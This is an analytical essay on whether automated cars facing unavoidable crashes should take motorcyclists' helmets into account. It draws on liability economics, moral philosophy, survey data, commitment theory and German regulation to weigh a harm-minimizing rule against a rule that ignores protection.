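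Under a negligence rule, careful drivers owe nothing for the injuries they cause, so drivers have a good reason to be careful but no reason to drive less. Even careful driving injures some pedestrians, and a driver who owes nothing for those injuries will, in Shavell's example, go for a drive on a whim. Pedestrians bear the injuries, so they cross the street carefully and walk fewer miles. If the law instead makes drivers pay unless the pedestrian was careless, drivers limit their mileage, but careful pedestrians walk too much because they can expect compensation.

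Whoever bears the harm that remains after everyone has taken care does less of the activity. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and losses can lead both sides to choose the right level of activity. A driver would have to bear the entire loss to choose the right mileage, and a pedestrian would have to bear it all to choose the right amount of walking, but a payment from one to the other can't make both bear the full loss.

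The harm-minimizing rule puts most of the remaining harm from forced choices on riders with helmets. To see how this affects mileage, suppose the example's chances and costs apply per thousand miles of riding instead of per year, and q is 0.01 again. If 75% of riders wear helmets, the costs per thousand miles are as follows.

| | With a helmet | Without a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Protection-blind rule | 1.05 | 1.50 |
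| Harm-minimizing rule | 1.125 | 1.125 |

People ride until another thousand miles is worth less to them than it costs. A helmeted rider who values those miles at 1.10 would ride them under the protection-blind rule but not under the harm-minimizing one. A bareheaded rider who values them at 1.20 would do the opposite. The harm-minimizing rule therefore replaces some helmeted miles with bareheaded ones, even if no rider changes what they wear.

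Riders no longer want to switch when 75% of them wear helmets, since riding then costs the same with or without one. If habit or an imperfectly enforced law keeps helmet use above that level, riding with a helmet costs more. With 90% of riders in helmets, a thousand miles costs 1.08 with a helmet and 1.05 without. If only one rider among thousands had no helmet, the car would spare that rider in every forced choice, and the same distance would cost that rider 1.00 and the others 1.05.

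The effect can also reinforce itself. As helmeted riders ride less, they make up a smaller share of the riders on the road, so each is more likely to be paired with a bareheaded rider, whom the car will spare. A helmeted rider's expected harm from forced choices rises from 0.33 per thousand miles when 90% of riders on the road wear helmets to 0.375 at 75% and 0.45 at 50%.

Lawmakers would find mileage harder to correct than helmet use. Police can see whether a rider is wearing a helmet, but a court would struggle to decide how many miles someone ought to travel, as Shavell says of drivers and pedestrians. He adds that mileage is only one example, and that people tend to choose badly on anything that affects accidents but falls outside the legal standard of care.

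The activity level of the people in the automated car also matters, because more trips mean more forced choices. In the helmet case they are safe whichever rider the car hits, so unless the law makes them pay for the injury, they have no reason to consider it when they decide how far to travel. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, examines the same problem in crashes between two automated vehicles. If each owner suffers a $25,000 loss, the crash costs $50,000, but each bears only half. Making each pay for the other's loss changes nothing, because the payments cancel out. He proposes that each owner bear their own loss and also pay $25,000 to the state, so that both face the full $50,000 when they choose a vehicle and decide how far to travel.

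### The missing third party

The harm-minimizing rule is an awkward fit for the standard economic model of accidents in which both sides can take care. John Prather Brown set out the model in 1973, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, summarizes it. An injurer spends x on care, a victim spends y, and an accident that does harm h has probability p(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more. The aim is to minimize the total cost:

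x + y + p(x, y)h

If injurers always paid in full, victims would choose y = 0, because they would be compensated for any loss. Under a negligence rule, the injurer takes exactly the care that the court requires and so owes nothing. The victim therefore expects to bear any loss and chooses y to minimize y + p(x, y)h. Since the injurer's care is already at the right level, that choice also minimizes the total cost.

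That last step fails in a forced choice. Suppose two riders spend y<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> on protection, and a car compares them and picks one as the victim. Once the choice arises, their chances of being the victim add up to one whatever they spend, so anything that lowers one rider's chance raises the other's. Each rider still bears their own losses, which would be enough in Brown's model. But a rider who goes without protection can now pass a loss to the other rider, and Brown's model doesn't include a second rider.

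Later models of automated cars mostly keep the two-party setup. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) models encounters between two human drivers, two automated vehicles or one of each. A crash becomes less likely and less severe as either vehicle takes more care. The paper does find that human drivers may become careless, but the reason is that automated vehicles make the road seem safer. Shavell's 2019 model likewise assumes that every accident involves exactly two vehicles. These are reasonable simplifications for studying who should pay after a crash. But a car in these models can't choose whom to hit, so their results can't show whether choosing the better-protected person discourages people from protecting themselves.

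Friedman's (2018) proposal to reform negligence law, *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, has the same gap. He argues that the usual rules work well only if courts know exactly how much care people should have taken and people never make mistakes. He would start by splitting a loss evenly between driver and pedestrian, then adjust the shares according to how much each made the accident more likely. If a driver on the phone doubled the chance of hitting a careful pedestrian, the pedestrian's share would be halved to 25%, and the driver would bear 75%.

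Wearing a helmet doubled the chance that the car would hit this rider instead of a bareheaded one. Taken literally, Friedman's adjustment would charge the rider for that increase, even though the helmet did not make a crash more likely and made the rider's injury less severe. A court could avoid this result by considering the chance that anyone would be hurt. Friedman designed the adjustment for accidents in which the victim's conduct affects whether a crash happens, so it goes wrong here, where that conduct affects only which rider the car hits.

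In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Feess and Muehlheusser (2022) model a car that must choose between protecting its passengers and protecting people outside. They start from people's reluctance to use cars that might sacrifice them, which Bonnefon's surveys also found. They then look for the level of passenger protection that best balances overall safety in a crash against persuading more people to switch to automated cars, which have fewer accidents.

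A car could make a similar compromise over helmets by sometimes hitting the bareheaded rider. In the worked example, helmet wearing falls to 75% if the car hits the helmeted rider in every mixed pair. If the car hit the helmeted rider in nine out of ten mixed pairs, everyone would wear a helmet and the yearly cost would return to 1.05. If forced choices were two and a half times as common (q = 0.025), that share would have to fall to eight out of ten to keep everyone wearing helmets.

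## The objection that the careful are treated unfairly

A helmeted rider hit by a car could agree that forced choices are too rare to change what anyone wears and still feel wronged. The car hit this rider rather than another because they had been careful, and that is true whatever other riders do. Philosophers have several explanations of what might be wrong with this, but some of them would not protect the helmeted rider.

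### Using a helmet against its wearer

According to Robohub, Lin objects that a car programmed to hit one kind of thing rather than another seems to follow a "targeting algorithm". Human drivers in a crash mostly react by instinct, but programmers make the decision long before anyone is in danger. Goodall returned to the helmet case in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020), where he suggested that either cars should leave some information out of their decisions or maximizing safety is too simple a strategy.

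The first worked example illustrates the helmeted rider's complaint. When one of two bareheaded riders buys a helmet and puts it on, that rider becomes 22.05 units worse off in a forced choice, while the other, who paid nothing, becomes 31.25 units better off.

The car doesn't quite use the helmeted rider as a tool, because it doesn't need the rider in the way that a doctor who kills a patient for organs needs the patient's body. If the rider had stayed at home, the car could have taken the empty path and hurt nobody. But the rule does rely on the helmet, which its owner bought for a different purpose.

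If a car hits a sturdy pedestrian instead of one with brittle bones, the sturdy pedestrian could say, just as a helmeted rider could, that the car hit them because they would be hurt less. If hitting someone for that reason were wrong in itself, it would be wrong in both cases. So the rider's complaint has to rest on the fact that they chose their protection and paid for it.

A defender of the rule might compare it to income tax, which also takes some of what people have worked for. But a worker who pays income tax normally still has more than if they had earned nothing. In a forced choice, the rule takes away the helmet's whole benefit and leaves its wearer worse off than if they had never bought one. A better defence is that, if forced choices are rare, wearing a helmet still benefits the rider over a lifetime. That reduces the unfairness but doesn't remove it for a rider who is hit.

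### Who made the crash happen

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Antti Kauppinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, connects fairness to responsibility for the danger. He starts from a modified version of harm minimization that he calls *Minimize Relevant Harms*. Under this principle, a driver should minimize the sum of expected harms but count a harm only if it is serious enough compared with the others at stake. Suppose a driver must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or starting a rock slide that would destroy a thousand parked cars. The driver should risk the rock slide, because no number of wrecked cars can outweigh the damage to the cyclist's arm.

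Kauppinen thinks this principle doesn't hold when some of the people at risk are responsible for the danger. In his case *Reckless*, three students race each other home from a party, jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. Ricky can't brake in time, so she must either hit all three or steer onto the footpath and hit Sven, who is walking back to work. Minimizing harm would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks that would be wrong, because the students' recklessness forced Ricky to choose, while Sven did nothing to bring the choice about.

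A second case, *Lost Runners*, changes only what the three people could have known. They are running the Stockholm marathon on a route that they rightly believe is closed to traffic, and misleading signs send them over a barrier into the path of a car. They caused the danger as much as the students did, but they could not have foreseen it. Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer toward the lone pedestrian to save the three.

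He sets out three conditions for being responsible, at least minimally, for a risky situation:

1. The person was in a position to know that their action created a non-negligible risk of such a situation.
2. They could have done something else without an unreasonable cost to themselves or others.
3. They acted voluntarily.

Someone who meets all three is *liable*, meaning they have lost their right not to suffer this particular harm. They need not deserve it, and Kauppinen says the students were "just kids having fun". A driver who can choose should normally shift the risk from people who aren't liable to people who are, ideally in proportion to how liable they are. The driver should turn to minimizing relevant harms only when liability doesn't settle the matter.

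Kauppinen adapts this from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defense, and it ultimately rests on a view about luck. The students took a gamble and lost, which philosophers call bad *option luck*. If Ricky hit Sven, Sven would suffer bad *brute luck*, which doesn't result from a gamble. Kauppinen finds it unfair to shift the harm from one person's gamble onto somebody who never took it.

The idea also appears in engineering. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a "responsibility principle" for software that plans a car's path, so that the planning takes into account how far people are responsible for creating a risk. One reason it gives is that pedestrians might otherwise run in front of automated cars, knowing the cars will stop.

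### Whether a bare head creates danger

Kauppinen does not discuss helmets, but his conditions can be applied to them. A rider with worn tires or no lights at night makes a crash more likely and may well be liable for one. Riding without a helmet usually doesn't make a crash more likely, and if both riders had worn helmets, the car would still have had to hit one of them. The bareheaded rider made their own injuries worse but did not create the situation, so they do not clearly meet the first condition.

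If neither rider is liable, or if both are slightly liable just for riding a motorcycle in traffic, Kauppinen's account requires the car to minimize relevant harms. Both riders face serious injury, so both harms are relevant, and the car should hit the rider with the helmet. The account therefore seems to give the helmeted rider no protection, even though it was designed to stop careful people from suffering for others' recklessness.

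One way to avoid this result is to argue that the bareheaded rider made the car's dilemma worse. The missing helmet made one of the car's two bad options more harmful, which gave the car a reason to hit the other rider instead. That could count as imposing a risk on that rider. Using the same numbers as before, the table shows how the expected harm to a rider who always wears a helmet depends on what the other rider wears.

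| What the car does | Other rider has a helmet | Other rider has none |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes harm | 26.65 | 53.3 |
| Ignores helmets | 26.65 | 26.65 |
| Hits a rider without a helmet if it can | 26.65 | 0 |

Under the harm-minimizing rule, a rider who goes without a helmet doubles the expected harm to the helmeted rider. If the rule is public and helmets are cheap, the rider without a helmet could have known this and avoided it by wearing one. All three of Kauppinen's conditions then seem to be met.

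But the table also shows a problem with the argument. Going without a helmet endangers the other rider only because cars minimize harm. If cars began to hit bareheaded riders on the ground that they were liable, going without a helmet would make other riders safer, so bareheaded riders would no longer be liable. The argument gives a reason to object to the harm-minimizing rule, but it can't support a rule of hitting the bareheaded rider instead.

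It also depends on how often forced choices occur. Kauppinen says that a sunbather in a park isn't responsible when a runaway car heads toward them, because the chance of that was negligible. If forced choices between motorcyclists are as rare as defenders of harm minimization believe, the risk that a bareheaded rider imposes on others might be negligible too. But Kauppinen adds that the size of the possible harm matters as well as its probability.

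The idea about luck supports the helmeted rider better than the formal conditions do. Going without a helmet is a gamble, because being hit without one adds 9.2 units of injury in the example. It seems fair that the rider who took the gamble should bear that extra injury. The harm-minimizing rule avoids it by hitting the helmeted rider, who then bears the entire crash. Hitting the bareheaded rider every time would go too far the other way, since that rider would bear the whole crash when their choice accounts for only the 9.2 units.

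Kauppinen also appeals to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real chance to avoid it. The bareheaded rider could have avoided the worse injury by wearing a helmet, whereas the helmeted rider would have had to take theirs off to avoid being the one the car would hit, which is hardly a fair chance.

### People outside the crash

Hübner and White look at who was already in danger before the car reacted. They argue that a car should not draw *uninvolved* people into a crash, even to reduce the number of deaths, and they offer two ways to decide who is uninvolved.

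The first comes from Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem. Foot thought that a doctor with a limited supply of a drug may give it to five patients who each need a little instead of one who needs it all, but may not kill one patient to give organs to five. Giving out the drug only involves choosing whom to help, while killing the patient violates a right against interference, which normally outweighs other people's right to help. On this reading, a person is uninvolved if the car would not have hit them had it done nothing. That may mean a car should never swerve into an occupied sidewalk or a neighboring lane.

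The second reading draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who imagined five railway workers on one track and a picnicker on another. The workers know about the danger and earn higher wages for it, but the mayor invited the picnicker and promised that the place was safe. If the mayor has to decide where a runaway trolley goes, Thomson thinks the picnicker has the stronger claim to be spared, even though five people will die. On this reading, people are uninvolved if they had not chosen to enter traffic and could reasonably expect to be safe where they were, as someone in a roadside café could.

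Neither version gives the helmeted rider special protection. Under Foot's distinction, the right belongs to whoever is out of the car's path, helmeted or not, so the car may not swerve from either rider into the other. On Thomson's version, both riders are involved because they chose to enter traffic and know its dangers. Hübner and White keep harm minimization for involved people, so the car would still hit the helmeted rider.

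The German commission's 2017 guidelines leave the same gap. Under the ninth rule, people who help to create traffic risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties" (quoted by Rafiee, Breakey and colleagues in *People's Perception and Expectation of Moral Settings in Autonomous Vehicles*). Motorcyclists help to create those risks whether or not they wear a helmet, so the rule doesn't distinguish riders who wear one from riders who don't.

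Hübner and White mention that carelessness, or ignoring warnings and prohibitions, may weaken a person's claims. A rider who broke a helmet law might then have a weaker claim to be spared than one who obeyed it. But Hübner and White don't say how much weaker, or whether it matters that the carelessness played no part in causing the crash.

### Hitting the other rider instead

Some people who sympathize with the helmeted rider conclude that the car should hit the rider without a helmet. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, also object to that choice, calling it "an uncomfortable form of technological paternalism" that may appear to punish people for breaking the law.

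Hitting the rider without a helmet would be extraordinary as a punishment. A rider stopped by the police can explain themselves, contest the charge and usually expect no more than a fine. In the worked example, the car would expose the same rider to a one-in-two risk of death, within a fraction of a second and without a hearing. Where adults may legally ride without a helmet, the rider would not even have broken the law.

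A supporter could reply that choosing a victim isn't punishing anyone. Kauppinen similarly says that the students Tom, Dick and Harry don't deserve to die but should bear the risk they created. That reply works for them because they caused the emergency. The bareheaded rider usually didn't, so it's hard to see what would justify singling them out except disapproval of how they ride.

This rule also has the problem that a car can't tell why someone lacks protection. A rider's helmet may have been stolen that morning, or a camera may fail to recognize the one they are wearing. The rule would also disadvantage children and people who can't afford better protection. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) reports one expert's view that automated vehicles must treat road users equally whatever their financial status.

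Kauppinen's conditions would excuse many of these people, since a child may not have acted voluntarily and a poor rider may have had no affordable alternative. But he doubts that present or near-future cars could apply the conditions. The reckless students and the lost runners make the same movements, and a human driver tells them apart by noticing their clothes and remembering that a marathon is on that day.

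These excuses also weaken the helmeted rider's own complaint. If the bareheaded rider is a child or could not afford a helmet, the car has injured the luckier rider to spare one who was not careless.

### What surveys have found

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank concerned with robot ethics and policy, ran the reader poll that Robohub published in July 2014. Hardly any respondents wanted the car to hit the helmeted rider. Most (78%) preferred that the car not use information it could gather about the riders, including the 3% who wanted it to choose with a random number generator. Asked whether a car should always hit people breaking traffic laws rather than people obeying them, 70% said no and 20% said yes.

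These results are a weak guide to public opinion, partly because Robohub published percentages without saying how many people answered. Respondents also weren't asked for their reasons, so someone who wanted the car to brake may have been thinking about fairness, incentives or whether machines should make such choices.

An Australian survey produced a very different result. Rafiee and colleagues surveyed 516 adults online between August and October 2021. In their helmet scenario, a pallet falls from a truck in front of an automated car with one passenger. Respondents knew that riding without a helmet was illegal. The shares below are calculated from the published percentages.

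| What the car should do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Swerve into a rider with a helmet, who is badly hurt but survives | 42% |
| Choose at random | 37% |
| Swerve into a rider without a helmet, who dies | 13% |
| Stay on course and hit the pallet, which kills the passenger | 7% |

Hitting the helmeted rider was the most popular answer, chosen by 67% of those who did not leave the matter to chance. Older people were more likely to leave it to chance, with 52% of those aged 65 and over doing so, compared with 22% of those aged 18 to 24.

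The two surveys asked about different injuries. Robohub's helmeted rider had a better chance of surviving, whereas in the Australian survey the helmeted rider was certain to survive and the unhelmeted rider was certain to die. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which the perceived risk of injury affected whether people would program a car to save five pedestrians or its driver. Perceived risk may also have affected opinions about helmets. The Australian respondents may have objected to using the helmet against its wearer and still thought that a death was worse. They also could not choose a car unable to detect helmets, an option that had been popular with Robohub's readers.

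Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, turns the Australian answers into a policy for cars. Rafiee calls the rider without a helmet "partially at fault" but would still spare that rider, since causing an injury is better than causing a death. Fault determines whom the car hits only when every option is fatal. In another of the survey's scenarios, a car had to hit either a cyclist or five people crossing the road illegally. Of the 237 respondents who did not choose at random, 58% would have hit the five, even though more people might die.

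Other surveys find that people are less willing to spare jaywalkers. The Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected more than 39 million answers, found a moderate preference in every region for sparing people who obeyed the law over jaywalkers, according to the World Economic Forum's *A self-driving car can choose who dies in a fatal crash*. *Should it stay, or swerve?* (Habla, Kataria and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence, from a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes. In its scenario, a huge rock falls in front of an automated car. The car can hit the rock, which kills everyone inside, or swerve and kill the pedestrians in the other lane. Respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices when the pedestrians were crossing properly and in 61% when they were jaywalking. The figure was 89% when the pedestrians were children crossing properly.

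So blame reduced people's willingness to protect the pedestrians but did not come close to eliminating it. The victim's age can cancel the effect of blame. Habla and colleagues cite a study of rail accidents in which people valued preventing a death about half as much if the victim was at fault, unless the victim was a child.

Like the bareheaded rider, the Swedish jaywalkers didn't cause the original emergency. The rock did, and the jaywalkers only made one of the car's options more harmful. Respondents still counted their conduct against them, so many people may think that someone who makes a dilemma worse bears some responsibility. But if the jaywalkers had stayed off the road, the car could have swerved without hurting anyone, whereas the car would still have had to hit somebody if the rider had worn a helmet.

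## The case for ignoring protection

Supporters of a protection-blind rule want designers to commit in advance to ignoring protection that people chose for themselves, even in a crash where considering it would reduce harm.

The designer first sets a public rule. People then choose how to protect themselves and, perhaps years later, the car faces a forced choice. At that point, hitting the helmeted rider does the least harm. But the designer can foresee that riders may protect themselves less if the car is free to minimize harm, so taking that freedom away can reduce harm overall.

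### Houses on a flood plain

Economists call this *time inconsistency*, where the best plan at the outset is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off with no houses there, but once houses are built, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People would live elsewhere if they knew the government would never build flood defenses. But they expect it to build them once there are enough houses, so they build there, and army engineers then build the dams and levees. The government's choice is sensible given the houses, but society ends up worse off than if the government had been unable to help.

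A promise not to help works only if people believe it. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out, the public has seen policymakers bail out flood victims before, so a promise not to do so again may not be credible.

In the helmet case, riding bareheaded is like building on the flood plain, and the car that spares bareheaded riders is like the engineers. The car's behavior is harder to defend because taxpayers share the cost of a levee, while the harm from sparing a bareheaded rider falls on one person who wore a helmet.

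Kydland and Prescott derive a condition for when choosing the best action at each moment gives the best result overall. A simplified version for helmets uses three quantities. Let a be the share of mixed pairs in which the car hits the helmeted rider, w the share of riders who wear helmets, and H the total of expected harm and helmet costs. Raising a slightly changes H at the rate

dH/da = ∂H/∂a + (∂H/∂w)(dw/da)

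The first term is the effect if nobody changes what they wear. It is negative because hitting helmeted riders does less harm. The second term is the effect through helmet use. If riders respond to the rule by wearing helmets less, dw/da is negative, and if more helmets would lower total harm, ∂H/∂w is also negative. The second term is then positive, which means extra harm. A car that minimizes harm in each crash accounts only for the first term. This causes no problem if the second term is zero, either because riders don't respond to the rule or because their response doesn't change total harm.

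So committing to a rule doesn't improve incentives when riders don't react to it, as in the worked example when forced choices were rare. Riders who do react needn't understand the rule perfectly. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people have some idea of how events will affect policy.

Patents are a closer parallel to helmets, because an inventor and a helmeted rider both invest first and can be taken advantage of later. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Few people would abolish patents for that reason, since inventors who expected to be copied would have less reason to invent, and the practical debate is about how long a patent should last. A commitment to reward precaution can also be partial. A patent rewards the inventor for a limited time, and a car that hit the helmeted rider in nine mixed pairs out of ten would still leave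 some reward for wearing a helmet.

In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a model of inflation, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so policymakers are always tempted to create a little more. People learn to expect it, and the economy ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment. A harm-minimizing car defeats its own purpose in the same way if everyone stops wearing helmets, as they did in the worked example when forced choices were most common.

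### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar trap in 1975. A Samaritan wants to help someone in need but also wants that person to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's payoffs, which range from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with the Samaritan's listed first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
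| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient can count on help and so works less, which leaves the Samaritan with a payoff of 3 instead of 4. Always refusing would make the recipient work but would leave the Samaritan with only 2. The Samaritan needs to make a believable promise to help only people who work. The recipient would then get 3 for working and 1 for not working.

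Buchanan called this the active dilemma. He also described a passive one, in which the Samaritan wants to help only if the recipient isn't working. By Sescon's analysis, it has two stable outcomes, one in which the recipient works and gets no help and one in which the recipient doesn't work and gets help. The helmet case is closer to this version, because a harm-minimizing car would favor a bareheaded rider over a helmeted one but would not favor either of two helmeted riders. A designer who rules out this favoritism from the start can steer riders toward the outcome in which they wear helmets.

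The protection-blind rule is also gentler than a promise to help only those who work. It gives the rider without a helmet an even chance of escaping. A rule modeled on that promise would spare only riders who wear helmets, so the rider without one would be hit every time.

Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. Extra food may lead a farming household to work less, while equipment and training may lead it to work more. A car that spares riders without helmets is like the extra food, because in a forced choice it protects them better than a helmet would.

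According to an article in ProMarket, an economics publication, Buchanan thought that most people weigh short-term harms and benefits and lack the "strategic courage" to make a painful refusal now to encourage better behavior later. The model in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* implies that the more altruistic Samaritans are, the less likely they are to show strategic courage. Similarly, the engineers who care most about preventing deaths may find it hardest to leave a rule in place after it has led to a bareheaded rider's death.

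One remedy is to hand the decision to an agent with fixed instructions. Schmidtchen, in *To Help or not to Help*, compares delegation with punishing recipients over repeated encounters and with changing the structure of the game, and concludes that only delegation works. Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, discuss Buchanan's interest in institutions that keep people from getting personally involved. An automated car resembles such an agent because nobody has to look at the two riders and decide.

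### How firmly software binds its maker

Being unable to act can be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying even $16,001 would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so a seller who knows about the bet can believe that $16,000 is the final offer.

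A carmaker's promise to ignore helmets is more convincing if its cars can't detect them. If the cars detect helmets but are instructed to ignore them, the carmaker could start using the information at any time.

Software keeps to a rule during a crash more reliably than a person would, but the carmaker will be tempted to change the rule in the weeks afterward. Suppose a rider without a helmet dies, and investigators find that the car could have hit a helmeted rider who would probably have lived. The family, reporters and perhaps a court will ask why the carmaker ignored information that might have saved a life. The carmaker could then use a single update to change the rule in every car it has sold.

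Schelling noticed that the house buyer's bet has a similar weakness, because the seller can offer the third party money to release the buyer. A carmaker bound only by its own promise can release itself, so a credible commitment needs someone else to enforce it.

German rules provide some of that enforcement. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill on autonomous driving, requires the maker to give the motor vehicle authority a binding declaration that each vehicle meets the technical requirements. If the authority revokes an operating permit, an appeal doesn't suspend the revocation. These powers would help enforce a protection-blind rule only if the law included one.

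The German commission's guidelines could be used to support or restrict helmet recognition. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wants makers to keep improving vehicles they have already delivered, where this is possible and reasonable, and a maker could present helmet recognition as such an improvement. The commission also opposes the use of self-learning systems that undermine its rules. That would stop retraining from quietly restoring helmet recognition, but again only if it had been forbidden in the first place.

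Riders also have to know about the commitment. They can't read the car's code, and if they wrongly believe that it targets riders with helmets, the protection-blind rule gives up the chance to reduce injuries and still doesn't encourage anyone to wear a helmet. A cynical maker might also announce that its cars ignore helmets while secretly programming them to minimize harm. If forced choices are rare, the pattern could take years to show up in crash records. The commission calls for public guidance on programming, reviewed by an independent body, which would make both problems less likely.

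### Which features to leave out

Goodall suggested leaving helmets out of the car's decision. For a designer worried about incentives, the natural test for what else to leave out is whether people can change it in response to the rule. They can take off a helmet or buy a car with a worse safety rating. Children can't change how fragile they are, so the car can consider their fragility without affecting anyone's precautions.

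Computer scientists study the general problem as *strategic classification*, which concerns decision rules whose subjects adapt to them. In a basic model, the designer publishes a rule f that scores people by their features. A person with features x can switch to features x′ at a cost of c(x, x′), and chooses x′ to maximize

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The designer should therefore judge a rule by the features people will have after they respond to it. If a rider is thinking of giving up a helmet, f is higher without the helmet because the car is less likely to hit them, and c includes the protection they would lose in ordinary accidents. An adult who would like the car to treat them as a child cannot change their age.

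In a typical example, a lender favors applicants with few credit cards. Some people close accounts to improve their score but are no more likely to repay, so the number of cards stops predicting repayment. By contrast, a rider who takes off a helmet does become easier to injure. The car's estimate stays accurate while the rider ends up worse protected, so more accurate sensors wouldn't solve the problem.

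Designers should leave out features that would reward people for making themselves less safe, but they don't need to leave out every feature people can change, because some changes are welcome. Pedestrians can choose to stay on the sidewalk, for example, and a car that never drives onto it rewards them for doing so.

| Feature | Can people change it in response? | Would counting it reward a dangerous change? | Result of the test |
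|---|---|---|---|
| Helmet | Yes | Yes | Leave out |
| Car's safety rating | Yes, when they buy a car | Yes | Leave out |
| Being drunk | Yes | Yes | Leave out |
| Heavy vehicle | Yes, when they buy one | Unclear | Disputed |
| Being on the sidewalk | Yes | No | Keep |
| Child's fragility | No | No | Keep |
| Brittle bones | No | No | Keep |

Heavy vehicles are disputed because weight protects the people inside but makes a crash worse for everyone else. If automated cars steered toward heavier vehicles, some buyers might choose lighter ones, which would make those buyers less safe but endanger other people less. Safety ratings matter less than helmets in practice, because people buy cars rarely and for many reasons besides safety, while a rider decides whether to wear a helmet before every trip.

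### Is a helmet a personal feature?

The German ethics commission's rules exclude almost the opposite set of features. They ban "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender and constitution. People can't change these in response to how cars are programmed, so the test above would let a car use them.

The commission was concerned with the equal standing of individuals, and it places their protection above "all other utilitarian considerations". *Tod durch Algorithmus?* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2020) explains a related argument from human dignity. The state must not treat a person as a mere object or interchangeable quantity, and if it lets algorithms decide between lives, it could look like it approves of the idea that some lives are worth more than others. This argument applies as much to a car that chooses between two helmeted riders as to one that chooses between a rider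 with a helmet and a rider without one.

The 2021 bill put a similar ban into legal form. It requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the system can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives further on the basis of personal characteristics ("anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). Hölzer describes the same requirement in the Act that followed. The clause doesn't define these characteristics or mention protective equipment.

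The commission's examples all describe the person, while a helmet is something a person puts on, which suggests that a helmet doesn't count as a personal characteristic. A carmaker could add that its car treats both deaths as equally bad and uses the helmet only to estimate how likely each one is, so it isn't weighting lives. The duty to reduce damage would then be a reason to take helmets into account.

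But the same reasoning would let the car estimate the injuries of a person with brittle bones, and the commission forbids distinctions based on physical constitution. A helmet protects its wearer much as a thicker skull would, so it would be strange if a car had to ignore skull thickness but could aim at someone because they wore a helmet. Although the narrower reading fits the rule's wording better, the broader one fits its purpose better, so a cautious maker would design the car to ignore helmets.

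The commission says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. That doesn't justify a harm-minimizing car's choice in the helmet case, because one rider is hurt either way. A maker who followed both the commission and the incentive test would program the car to ignore chosen protection as well as age and frailty. The car could still consider the number of people at risk and the speed and angle of each possible collision.

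The commission also doubted that anyone can settle genuine dilemmas in advance. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but isn't necessarily culpable, because a court can consider the circumstances afterward. The commission thought such judgments couldn't readily be turned into general rules for software. This objection applies to both the protection-blind rule and harm minimization, since both settle the matter before the crash, but a car without a rule for such cases will still hit someone.

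### Tossing a coin or braking in lane

The simplest protection-blind rule for two otherwise similar riders is to choose at random. Kydland and Prescott note in a footnote that a randomized policy can be best when people anticipate it, but is unnecessary in a game against nature. Randomizing never helps a car deal with ice, but it can help when riders are deciding whether to wear helmets, because under this rule a helmet makes an injury milder without making a collision more likely.

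It is hard to prove that a choice was random, though. After a single crash, a fair draw looks the same as a biased one, so investigators would need to examine the software or many crashes. Choosing at random can also make the car swerve when braking in a straight line would be safer.

Braking in lane avoids both difficulties. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, argues that it should be the default response in a crash until cars can adequately estimate the risks of swerving. When a car swerves, other road users may react unpredictably, including some the car hasn't detected. If it leaves the road, it may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle.

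An existing regulation already comes close to this. United Nations Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car while a person stays ready to take over. It is binding in the European Union. By Hölzer's account, it allows a car to swerve to avoid a collision on three conditions:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the car's occupants and for other road users.
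2. The car won't collide with another vehicle or road user in its predicted path.
3. It won't force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The second condition rules out the classic helmet case, since a car heading for one rider may not swerve into the other. The regulation does this without mentioning helmets. It doesn't settle what should happen when both riders are already in the car's path and braking can't save both.

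Public opinion offers some support for refusing to choose. Hölzer discusses a study by Bigman and Gray that gave people the option of treating both sides equally. The share who would save people of higher social status was 79.7% without that option and 12.7% with it. When the people differed in age, 61.1% of respondents preferred equal treatment. A recent book reported that 81.6% would still save the larger group, but Hölzer thinks the book has two figures reversed and that 81.6% chose equal treatment. However, the study found that 53.1% would spare people who obeyed the rules, so a helmeted rider might get more sympathy where helmets are compulsory.

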